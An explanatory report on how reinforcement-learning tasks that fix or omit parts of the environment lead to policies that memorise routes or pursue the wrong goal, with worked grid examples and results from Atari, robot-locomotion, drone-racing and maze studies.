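# Over-specified and under-specified tasks in reinforcement learning, and why the resulting policies fail to generalise

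## What a task definition contains, and two ways it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. A designer defines a task, which consists of a world to act in and a rule for assigning reward. A training algorithm then runs the agent through the task repeatedly and strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, without anyone showing the agent the right action.

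The agent learns the task as written, which may not be the task the designer intended. Designers can hold too much constant. An agent that always starts in the same place, with the same goal on the same map, can succeed by memorising one solution, which may be useless once the start, goal or map changes. Designers can also leave out something the agent needs, such as the position of a goal it cannot see, or a reward that is higher for the intended goal than for some other goal. The agent may then learn nothing useful, or become very good at the wrong thing. Training scores often don't reveal these problems because, while the training conditions last, an agent can get full reward by memorising a solution or pursuing the wrong goal.

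### The parts a designer has to write down

Even a toy task, such as a 5×5 grid with one agent and one goal cell, requires seven decisions before training can start.

- The *states*: every situation the world can be in. Here a state is a pair, the agent's cell and the goal's cell.
- The *actions*: up, down, left and right.
- The *transitions*: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. A move shifts the agent by one cell, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was.
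- The *reward*: 1 on arrival at the goal, 0 for every other move.
- The *start-state distribution*: the probability with which each state begins an episode, an episode being one attempt at the task.
- The *observation function*: how much of the state the agent sees. It might see only its own coordinates, or the goal's as well.
- The *end of the episode*: arrival at the goal, or 20 moves, whichever comes first.

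Published tasks have the same structure. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses *Unlockenv*, a door-opening task from the Minigrid library of grid worlds. The agent has seven actions and a partial view centred on itself. The episode ends when the door opens or the time limit of n_max steps runs out. Opening the door after n steps earns 1 − 0.9 × n/n_max, so a quick success earns nearly 1 and success on the last step earns 0.1. Because the time limit appears in both the reward and the rule for ending the episode, a designer who changes it for one purpose also changes it for the other.

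That kind of dependence between parts causes serious problems. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, had language-model systems write complete robot training tasks from plain descriptions, and counted separately how many of the programs ran and how many produced a policy that could perform the task. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote programs that ran in nine out of ten attempts on each of three tasks (two walking robots and an arm that lifts an object). None of them produced a working policy. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for zero successes on all three tasks.

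The failed tasks the researchers inspected by hand had parts that contradicted each other. In one, from the coding agent Codex, the robot's observations included its velocity relative to its own body, but the reward depended on its velocity relative to the world, and the two differ as soon as the robot turns. Another penalised a humanoid for any body height below 1.10 metres and ended the episode below 0.85 metres, which left it little room to stumble and learn to recover.

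### Policies, returns and decision processes

A *policy* is the rule that training produces. It maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action, written π(a|s). The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal on its eighth move gets a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, and one that needs all 20 moves gets about 0.14. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 1, the return in the grid is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which simplifies the arithmetic below.

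The standard mathematical form for a task is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple (S, A, R, T, p) of states S, actions A, a reward function R, a transition function T(s′|s, a) and a start-state distribution p(s₀). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The tuple does not include the end of the episode, which is set in the definition of the return (the sum of rewards) as a fixed number of steps. Some tasks have no fixed end and use discounting to keep the sum finite.

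A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations O and an observation function φ, and the policy receives φ(s) instead of the state s. A *memoryless policy* acts only on the current observation. Other policies use the whole history of observations, actions and rewards, for instance through a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from step to step. These policies can infer things during an episode that no single observation reveals. A *goal-conditioned policy* also receives a description of the current goal as input.

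The definition so far does not let the task vary between episodes. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the *contextual MDP* to allow this. It has a set of contexts C, shared sets of states S and actions A, and a function that assigns to each context c an MDP M(c) with its own transitions, rewards and start-state distribution. The motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, gender, location and device. Each visit is an episode, and the visitor stays the same throughout, though the website may not know who it is. Something counts as context if it stays fixed within an episode and may vary between episodes.

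Kirk and colleagues include the context in the state, as a component that stays fixed throughout an episode, and add a distribution p(c) from which each episode's context is drawn. An *instance* is the task under one particular context, often called a level in game-like benchmarks. The context can be just a random seed. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, a seed determines each level, and the standard protocol is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full distribution.

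### One grid, four versions

In the grid, the context consists of the start and goal cells. Four versions of the task differ in what varies between episodes and what the agent sees.

- Version (a) has a fixed start (bottom left) and a fixed goal (top right), which makes one start–goal pair. The agent can get away with reciting eight moves, four up and four right, without looking at anything.
- Version (b) has a random start and the same fixed goal, so 24 pairs. One arrow per cell, all leading to the same corner, is enough, and the agent needs no notion of a goal.
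- Version (c) has a random start and a random goal, and the agent sees only its own cell. It can get away with knowing nothing about the goal's position, because nothing it sees at the outset would reveal it, and the most it can learn is a good way to search.
- Version (d) has a random start and a random goal, and the agent sees both cells. It has to use the goal's coordinates, though if every pair appears in training a table of 600 memorised answers serves as well as the general rule "get closer".

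The 600 comes from multiplying 25 possible goal cells by the 24 remaining start cells. The pairs are ordered because walking from one corner to another is a different problem from walking back.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, show that when the observation contains everything that affects rewards and transitions, a contextual MDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP in which the context only determines the start state. Their example is Four Rooms, a grid in which the start, the goal and the doorways all vary and the agent sees the whole map as an image. Likewise, a random goal in version (d) is just a random start in a state space that includes the goal's cell. Fixing the start and fixing the goal are then the same mistake, because both make training begin in too few of the possible states. This equivalence does not hold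 for version (c), because its observation omits the cell that determines where the reward is.

*Zero-shot generalisation* is performance on unseen instances with no further training. To measure how much a policy loses on them, write J(π, C) for the expected return of policy π averaged over the contexts in a set C. The *generalisation gap*, as Kirk and colleagues define it, is

GenGap(π) = J(π, training contexts) − J(π, test contexts)

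Suppose training on version (b) has produced the policy "go up until the top row, then go right". It reaches the top-right corner from every start, so its average training return is 1. On the 600 pairs of version (d), it succeeds only if the goal is one of the cells directly above the start or further right along the top row. This happens in 100 of the 600 pairs, so the average return is 1/6 and the gap is 5/6. Excluding the 24 pairs it trained on lowers the success rate slightly, to 76 in 576. But the same policy has a gap of zero between versions (a) and (b). A reported gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which instances each return was averaged over.

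A useless policy can also have a small generalisation gap. An agent that walks into the wall until time runs out scores 0 in both training and testing, so its gap is 0. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about random policies, and they recommend test performance as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement.

### Over-specified and under-specified tasks

An *over-specified task* is a training setup that fixes something that will vary when the policy is used. Whether a task is over-specified therefore depends on the use. Version (a) is a good task for a machine that will always carry the same part from the same bench to the same bin. Version (d), the most varied of the four versions with a visible goal, is still over-specified if the agent will later encounter inner walls or a 7×7 grid.

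*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five parts of a task that can change between training and use: the start-state distribution, the observations, the transitions, the reward, and the way the system carries out the actions the policy selects. The list is useful for checking what a setup has fixed. In the benchmarks and grid experiments they examined, the ranking of learning methods depended on which part had changed, and no method was best for every type of change. A policy's success with random start states is therefore poor evidence that it will cope with a new goal.

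An *under-specified task* is a training setup whose observations or rewards do not determine what the agent should do. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a near-minimal example of inadequate observations. The context and the action can each be 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees the context can earn 1 every time. If the context is hidden, both values are equally likely, and the episode lasts one step, every policy earns one half on average. Training cannot improve on that, because the agent's observations lack the necessary information. Showing the agent some context helps only if what it sees is enough to tell the environments apart, a condition that *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly. Version (c) has a milder form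 of the same defect, since the agent has 20 moves and can use some of them to search.

On the reward side, the agent may see everything and still face a reward that fits more than one goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Let R be the intended reward function and R̃ a rival, called a proxy. An instance is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R̃ on that instance is also optimal for R. Training on such an instance gives no signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. When it does, the best route to the cheese is also the best route to the corner.

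One setup can have both faults. Suppose the agent in version (b) sees a picture of the grid with the goal drawn as a green square. The goal never moves, so the task is over-specified for any use in which it will. The fixed goal also makes the task under-specified, because the green square is always in the top-right corner and the agent gets the same reward whichever of the two it learns to seek. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a failure with this cause, in which agents that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level ran past the coin once the experimenters moved it.

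Varying the goal's position fixes both faults if the agent can observe that position. If it can't, version (b) becomes version (c), and the task goes from over-specified to under-specified. Biedenkapp gives designers a similar warning about *domain randomisation*, which means drawing environment parameters at random in each training episode. When the context is hidden, the same action in the same observed state can have opposite outcomes, so the choice of what to randomise matters a good deal. Designers have to decide separately what to vary and what to let the agent observe, and they can get either one wrong.

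### Other meanings of "underspecified"

Other work uses "underspecified" in different senses. Some are harmless, as when Je-Gal and colleagues apply it to a vague written request. Three others are established enough to cause confusion, and one of them is nearly the opposite of the definition above.

Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a task underspecified when researchers let one instance stand for a whole family. Their main case is traffic-signal control. Intersections differ in lanes, turn configurations and traffic inflow, yet many studies evaluate on only one or a few of them, which turned out to distort the ranking of methods. By the definitions above, such a setup is *over*-specified, because the experiment fixes the intersection. The label "underspecified" also fits, because the phrase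 "traffic-signal control" leaves the intersection open.

They also ask a slightly different question, which is whether a learning *method* works across the family when a separate model is trained for each instance. They expressly set aside whether a single policy generalises. *IntersectionZoo* (2024), a later benchmark from the same group, formulates its problem in terms of contextual MDPs and uses the term "intra-task generalization" when training and test environments come from the same task.

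Work on environment design uses "underspecified" as a neutral term. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) apply it to an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, that an algorithm sets during training. Formally, they add a parameter set Θ to a POMDP, and choosing values for the parameters gives a fully specified POMDP. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares an underspecified environment to a level editor.

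This is nearly a contextual MDP, except that the designer supplies no distribution over the parameters, because the algorithm chooses one. Dennis and colleagues also allow the parameters to change at every time step, for example as extra forces on a simulated robot, whereas a context stays fixed for the episode. Researchers still use the word this way. For example, *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Dennis and colleagues' definition.

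D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write about supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, much as a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions. These predictors may behave very differently in use, even if their training differed only in the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where the training data favour the wrong answer and one would expect identically trained models to share the defect.

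In version (a) of the grid, a memoryless policy that picks one action per cell needs the right move in the eight cells along its route and can take any action in the other 16. This means 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies follow the same route and earn the same perfect return. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found that policies can differ in internal structure even when they visit the same states and take the same actions. Ensembles built from such policies held up better under changed conditions than single policies did.

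| Who uses the word | What is missing | In the grid | In the terms defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayawardana and colleagues | The rest of the family | Testing on version (a) and reporting on "navigation" | Over-specified |
| Dennis and colleagues | Values for the free parameters | The grid before anyone has placed the start and the goal | Neither: a template for tasks |
| D'Amour and colleagues | Grounds for preferring one of many equal scorers | The 4.3 billion policies in version (a) | A possible result of either fault |

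Papers also differ in what they mean by "task". *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) defines a task as the environment instance that one context determines, which would make version (d) 600 tasks. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) use "task" for the instruction, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and "level" for the place where the agent carries it out. Jayawardana and colleagues use "task" for the whole family of instances, as this report does, so version (d) is a single task with 600 instances. A claim that an agent "generalises across tasks" can therefore mean anything from finding a goal in a different cell to following an instruction it has never seen.

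## Fixed start states and memorised action sequences

Version (a) of the grid has one start and one goal, and an agent can master it without learning anything about the rest of the grid. The reason lies in how training works. Reinforcement learning changes a policy on the evidence of states the agent has been in, and one common family of algorithms makes this explicit. When Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, train simulated robots, they compute each update from the quantity

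g = (1/T) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over the T steps the agent has just taken, so it has no term for a state the agent never entered. A, the advantage, estimates how much better action aₜ turned out than the policy's average behaviour in state sₜ. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make aₜ more likely in that state. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than average and less likely if it turned out worse.

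In version (a), a shortest path touches only 9 of the 25 cells, including the goal, so training does not constrain the policy's arrows in the other 16. Suppose the agent learns to go up the left-hand column and then along the top row. Its training score is perfect whichever way the other 16 arrows point. If they all point up, it reaches the goal from all 24 possible starts. If they all point down, it succeeds only from the eight non-goal cells on its path, and its average return over random starts is 1/3.

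The agent doesn't even need arrows, because with one start state and deterministic transitions, its past moves determine where it is. It can work out its position by counting moves, without looking at the grid. For every policy that uses observations, there is a fixed list of actions that earns the same return. Engineers call behaviour that ignores observations *open-loop* and behaviour that responds to them *closed-loop*.

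How badly a memorised list fails from a new start depends partly on luck. In version (a), any list of four ups and four rights reaches the top-right corner from every cell, because the outer wall blocks the surplus moves. If the goal is in the centre instead, the list "up, up, right, right" works from only 4 of the 24 starts. A few successful runs from new starts are therefore weak evidence that a policy's actions depend on the agent's position.

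### Why early exploration often doesn't prevent this

One objection is that the agent moves more or less at random early in training, so over many episodes it visits most of the 25 cells and ought to learn something about them.

An agent that stores its estimates in a table may retain what it learned away from the best path, because each cell has its own entry and later trips along that path leave the other entries unchanged. But those entries can be inaccurate. Many algorithms learn a value for each action, which is the expected return after taking it, and calculate it partly from their own estimates for the next state. Exploration often takes the agent to states where it then tries actions its policy wouldn't choose. Weltevrede and colleagues explain that the estimates for the policy's own actions in those states remain poor, and the errors spread to earlier states.

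They tested this in Four Rooms with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. Adding some random moves to its training data slightly improved results on new layouts but made its value estimates less accurate. Heavy exploration throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions, but it generalised worse than a method that effectively widens the start-state distribution. In that method, the agent wanders for a random number of steps, discards that experience, and begins the real episode wherever it has ended up.

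A further difficulty with neural networks is that one set of weights determines behaviour in every state, so late training on a few states can undo what the network learned earlier about the others. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) reports this in small grid worlds. One of them, Key2Door, is a corridor with a key near the left end and a door at the right end. The agent always starts at the far left. Its current observation doesn't show whether it has the key, but it can remember where it has been.

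That memory matters while the agent is still wandering. Once it walks straight to the key and then to the door in every episode, it can rely on its position alone, because it always has the key from the third cell onwards. The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from episodes played by the current policy. They tested it by starting it in the second-to-last cell, close to the door and without the key. The test return first rose along with the training return, then fell as the agent committed to one route.

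Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. The policy's own regular behaviour creates a correlation, here between position and having the key, and the network comes to rely on it. Work on imitation learning had described similar misleading correlations, but *Breaking Habits* (2025) points out that the agent doesn't help create those.

Their other main example is a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals to choose. An agent that always takes one route on green and another on purple can forget the signal and infer the correct goal from its position. The researchers then put a patch of ice in the middle that made the agent slide from one route to the other, and the agent could no longer pick the right goal. The goals and rewards had not changed, and the agent could have reached the same positions by its own moves during training.

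Old or varied data prevented much of the damage. A DQN agent keeps past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, the agent still handled the icy maze long after it had settled on its routes. With a buffer of 10,000, its test return dropped, because the buffer discards the oldest steps first and soon held little except near-identical trips. Keeping 10% random actions to the end of training, instead of letting exploration decay to zero, made even the small buffer work. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones was enough in the maze. Random actions could be insufficient in Key2Door, probably because a few of them seldom take an agent to the far end of the corridor without the key.

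So early exploration can help, provided that what the agent learned from it was accurate and that training keeps refreshing that knowledge. These are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues do not settle how common the problem is in realistic ones. The Atari, robot and drone experiments below give some idea.

### Replayed action sequences in Atari games

The best-known case of outright memorisation comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets learning programs play Atari 2600 games. Neither the console nor the early versions of the software had any source of randomness, so every game began in the same state and the same joystick inputs always produced the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe the Brute, an algorithm some of them had designed to exploit this.

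The Brute builds a tree of everything it has tried. Each node is a complete history of actions and observations since the game began. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once at a node is enough to learn its outcome. The algorithm works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far, replays that sequence, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. It does not recognise similar situations, so it cannot apply what it learns after one history to another.

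After 50 million frames of play, this crude method beat both DQN and a simpler learning method on two of five games, Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier evaluation under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Researchers had already tried to discourage memorisation by varying the start. With *random no-ops*, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps before it begins to play. A single memorised list of actions then no longer works in most games, though in Freeway the no-ops have no effect. But the rest of the game remains deterministic, so a program can store a separate list for each possible start. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, and they make the same criticism of starting the agent from positions that human players had reached.

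Their own remedy, *sticky actions*, adds randomness to every step. When the agent chooses action a, the game executes

- a, with probability 1 − ς;
- the previously executed action again, with probability ς.

They set ς to 0.25. In the grid, an eight-move list that alternates up and right changes action seven times, so the chance that every move is executed as planned is 0.75⁷, or about 13%. For a list with a hundred changes, the chance is roughly 3 in 10 trillion. A closed-loop policy can respond to a failed move by trying again. The rule is also less disruptive than replacing actions with random ones, which in a game like Q\*bert can send the player off a ledge.

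| Game | The Brute, deterministic | The Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each agent in the DQN columns was trained and scored under the same rule, so the table shows that DQN can learn a good policy when actions are sticky. It doesn't show whether a DQN agent trained in a deterministic game has memorised its actions. Testing that requires training an agent in the deterministic game and then scoring it after changing something about the game.

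In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a strong variant of DQN from the standard start of Amidar, then tested it from altered ones. Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a board for the first time. When they filled in one segment before play began, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change if anything left it closer to finishing the level. When they placed the player at a random spot, the agent mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had completed a single segment.

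Random placement doesn't make the game much harder in itself. An agent that Witty and colleagues trained with random placement earned 90% of the standard agent's usual score. Beginning every training episode with 50 random actions also helped, and the resulting agent scored up to nearly twice as much as the standard agent on the altered boards and when started from human players' positions. Training for longer from the standard start made generalisation slightly worse, which is consistent with the agent gradually settling into a routine.

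Memorised action sequences can serve as training data for a policy. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a method that saves promising game states, returns to them and explores from there. Go-Explore found action sequences with superhuman scores in all 55 Atari games tested. But the researchers regarded these sequences as brittle, and on 11 difficult games they added a second phase that used them as demonstrations to train a policy under sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score rose from 24,758 for the sequences to 43,791 for the trained policies, while in Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588. By then researchers had largely stopped using random no-ops, which Ecoffet and colleagues call deprecated.

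### Walking robots that know one gait

A simulated robot usually can't rely on a fixed list of motor commands, because small errors would build up until it fell. It can instead learn to stay within a narrow band of postures and speeds.

Rajeswaran and colleagues found this in a popular set of simulated walking, hopping and swimming tasks. The tasks started the robot in almost the same pose every time, and many also ended the episode when it fell. They called the resulting policies "trajectory centric". The walker walked very well if it began upright and close to its usual gait, but a small push could bring it down, and it couldn't get up again. The swimmer couldn't turn if something changed its heading.

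The size of the network didn't cause the problem. Rajeswaran and colleagues got competitive scores on most of these tasks with linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of sensor readings plus a constant. Evidently, even a simple policy can represent a good gait along one narrow track.

They then started some training episodes with the walker lying face down, and others with the swimmer pointing in a random direction. They also changed the rewards and the robots' strength and weight, and stopped ending episodes when a robot fell, so the new tasks differ from the old ones in several ways. The effect of varied starts is easier to isolate among the policies trained without this early ending. Of these, the ones with varied starts coped best with half-second pushes, even though nobody had pushed the robots during training.

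Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, measured the effect more systematically by varying the width of the start-state distribution with one parameter, κ. By default, their simulator sets each joint at random within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of zero. They instead drew each joint angle uniformly between κθ_min and κθ_max, where θ_min and θ_max are the joint's physical limits. At κ = 1 the robot can start in any pose its joints allow, and κ = 0 denotes the narrow default starts. They trained some policies on the same width as the test and others only on narrow starts, and averaged the returns over ten runs.

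| Robot | κ in the test | Return after training on matching starts | Return after training on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

The fair comparison is along each row, between policies tested on the same starts. On Walker2D at κ = 0.5, policies trained on the wider starts had a return of 1,793, while those trained on narrow starts had a return of 199, a loss of almost nine tenths. Comparing 199 with the return of 2,459 from training and testing on narrow starts would overstate the effect of training on the wrong starts, because some of the wider starting poses are harder even for policies trained on them.

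Policies trained from a wider range of start states generally learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, even on the starts they had trained on. A narrower range may be the better choice for a robot that will always begin in the same pose and never stumble.

HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, lost no performance. Reda and colleagues believe that starting poses matter less for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant because both are stable after falling and quickly settle into similar positions from a wide range of poses. A policy trained on a narrow range of starts therefore soon reaches states it encountered in training, whereas Walker2D falls into states that are new to its policy.

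That is a plausible explanation for HalfCheetah, but it can't be complete, because Ant lost about half its return. The rules for ending an episode may also matter. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, left HalfCheetah out of their tests because their simulator lets the episode continue after the robot falls over, so a bad start wastes some time but doesn't end the run. Reda and colleagues used a different simulator, so this is only a possible factor in their result.

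Random joint angles can also be criticised as poses no robot would ever get into. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each policy in the middle of a successful run by another, independently trained policy for the same robot. The other policy had gone on to do well from there, so the pose was clearly manageable. They trained 160 agents on four robots and counted how often each fell after taking over.

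Humanoid agents trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests and in 81.6% of these handovers, even though the other agents were trained with the same algorithm and differed only in random seed. Soft actor-critic, which rewards varied behaviour during training, did better, but its failure rate still rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Each agent had learned its own upper-body posture and had trouble returning to it from another agent's. Ant agents trained with PPO failed only about 3% to 4% of the time. Together with Reda and colleagues' figures, this suggests that an Ant in an unfamiliar pose usually stays on its feet but may not run well.

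Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by sometimes starting training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training. For soft actor-critic, this cut the failure rate by more than a factor of three in most settings, without additional simulated experience. The method addresses the weakness that Suau and colleagues identified because it keeps old states in the training data after the agent has stopped visiting them by itself.

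### Racing drones trained on one track

The same failure is expensive in drone racing, because one crash at full speed can destroy the aircraft. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train policies to fly through a series of gates on a single track. They then tested the policies in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, with 25 attempts per track and small random shifts in the starting position. An attempt succeeded if the drone completed at least one lap without crashing.

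The single-track policies succeeded 0.0% of the time. Rounding may hide a rare success, because a separate score that combines success with lap time was very slightly above zero. The tracks were flyable, since a policy that the same team trained on many tracks completed 69.8% of attempts.

The policy received the drone's orientation and velocity, its previous command, the position of the next gate relative to the drone, and the position of the following gate relative to the next one. In principle, that is enough to steer towards any gate. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the low success rate on new tracks. The new turns could still simply have been too difficult, so Green and colleagues ran two more specific tests.

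One experiment took a policy trained on a figure-of-eight track and added a gate directly on the path it already flew. The drone could have flown exactly as before, but after clearing the new gate it became unstable and crashed. This was probably because the extra gate changed the policy's inputs, which briefly described a pair of gates that had never occurred in training. By the time the familiar gates were next again, the drone had presumably drifted from its usual speed and angle.

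In the other test, they ran a policy trained on a track called BigS on a different track, Kidney. The policy turned right at the first gate, as BigS required, but Kidney required a different turn, and it crashed. No one had given these policies a path to follow, but they appear to have found a fast one and then learned to reproduce it.

Earlier experience gave no lasting protection. When Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks in turn, it learned each track well, but its success on the previous tracks fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next one. A network that forgets an entire track it had mastered is unlikely to retain what it learned from a few early detours.

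The researchers also looked at the critic, a second network that PPO uses during training to predict the return from each state. They mapped the critic's predictions as they varied the drone's horizontal position around the first gate of a track called SplitS, keeping the rest of the observation fixed. The critic for the single-track policy predicted high values in one narrow corridor, while the critic for the policy trained on many tracks predicted them across a broad area leading through the gate.

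The maps are consistent with memorisation, but they are weaker evidence than the extra gate, which required a flight the policy had already mastered. A critic estimates how well its own policy will do, so if a policy crashes whenever it leaves its usual line, an accurate critic will show a narrow corridor whatever the reason for the crashes. The critic may also be wrong about positions it has rarely seen.

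## Fixed goals, maps and object layouts

Varying the start state prevents an agent from memorising a single route, but it doesn't address anything else the designer has held constant. An agent that has mastered version (b) of the grid, with its random start and fixed goal, can reach that goal from any start, but all its arrows still lead to the top-right corner.

That is why the up-then-right policy succeeded on only 100 of the 600 start–goal pairs in version (d). No other policy that takes a shortest path to the corner and stays there would do better. Such a policy succeeds only if the goal lies on its path. From each start, the number of cells it enters equals the start's distance from the corner, and these distances add up to 100 over the whole grid.

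### How a constant goal gets into the weights

Many algorithms learn a value for each state, as the racing drones' critic did. In version (b), with γ = 0.9, a cell that is d moves from the goal has a correct value of 0.9^(d−1), so the agent can reach the goal from anywhere by moving to cells with higher values.

These values amount to a table of distances to one place, and they don't take the goal as an input. If the designer moves the goal to the bottom left, the values still rise towards the top right until further training changes them. *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the goal in standard deep reinforcement learning as "hardcoded in neural network parameters", so the network must be retrained for every new target.

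Adding the goal's coordinates to the input does not help if they never change. Suppose a unit in the first layer of the network computes

h = f(w_s·s + w_g·g + b)

where s is the agent's position, g is a goal coordinate, b is a constant, and the w's are learned weights. While g is constant, the term w_g·g only adds to b. Training can get the total right, but it has no data on how h should change when g does. If the designer happens to code the goal's coordinate as 0, w_g receives no updates at all and keeps its random initial value. When the goal later moves to g′, the input to f shifts by w_g(g′ − g), which is an essentially arbitrary amount.

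An input can also be redundant without being constant. *LangForce* (2026) considers robots that receive a camera image v and a written instruction ℓ and choose an action a. It uses the inequality

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other to someone who already has the image. The right side measures how uncertain that person is about the instruction. If every scene in the training data has its own fixed instruction, the right side is about zero, so the left side must be too. The policy can then fit the data while ignoring the instruction, because the image predicts it.

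This bound concerns the training data. A network that could already use the input before this training may still use it, as one of the robot models below does to some extent.

### Mazes in which one thing varies at a time

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) randomised the start, the goal and the map in stages to find out what agents learn when these vary. Their agent moved through three-dimensional mazes and received the view in front of it and its previous action and reward. Its network was recurrent, so it could in principle remember the maze during an episode.

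The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal. It then reappeared in the same maze and could seek the goal again until 1,200 steps had passed. The goal stayed in one place throughout each episode, even in the stages where it moved between episodes. Small extra rewards encouraged exploration, and a penalty discouraged the agent from staying close to the walls.

An agent that remembers the maze should return to the goal faster than it first found it. To measure this, Dhiman and colleagues used a ratio from earlier work:

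Latency-1:>1 = (N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

Here N is the number of times the agent reached the goal, and τᵢ is the step at which it did so for the i-th time. An agent that reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 needed 300 steps for the first trip and 100 on average for the others, so its ratio is 3. A second measure compares the return trips with the shortest possible ones:

Distance-inefficiency = Σ Lᵢ / Σ pᵢ

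Lᵢ is the distance the agent travelled on its i-th return trip, and pᵢ is the approximate length of the shortest route. A value of 1 means the agent took the shortest route every time.

| Stage | Goal | Start | Maze | Latency-1:>1 | Distance-inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| 2 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | About 1 | About 1 |
| 3 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
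| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | About 1 | Large |

In stages 1 and 2, the latency ratio is 1 because the agent had learned the goal's location in training, so its first trip was as quick as the rest. Stage 2 is the maze equivalent of version (b), and the agent took nearly the shortest route from every start. In stage 5, the ratio is also 1, but this is because finding the goal once did not help the agent find it again.

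In the intermediate case, where the maze was familiar but the goal was placed at random, the agent first had to search for the goal. It returned to the goal faster afterwards, but not by the shortest routes. The near-perfect performance in stages 1 and 2 therefore depended partly on the goal staying in the same place.

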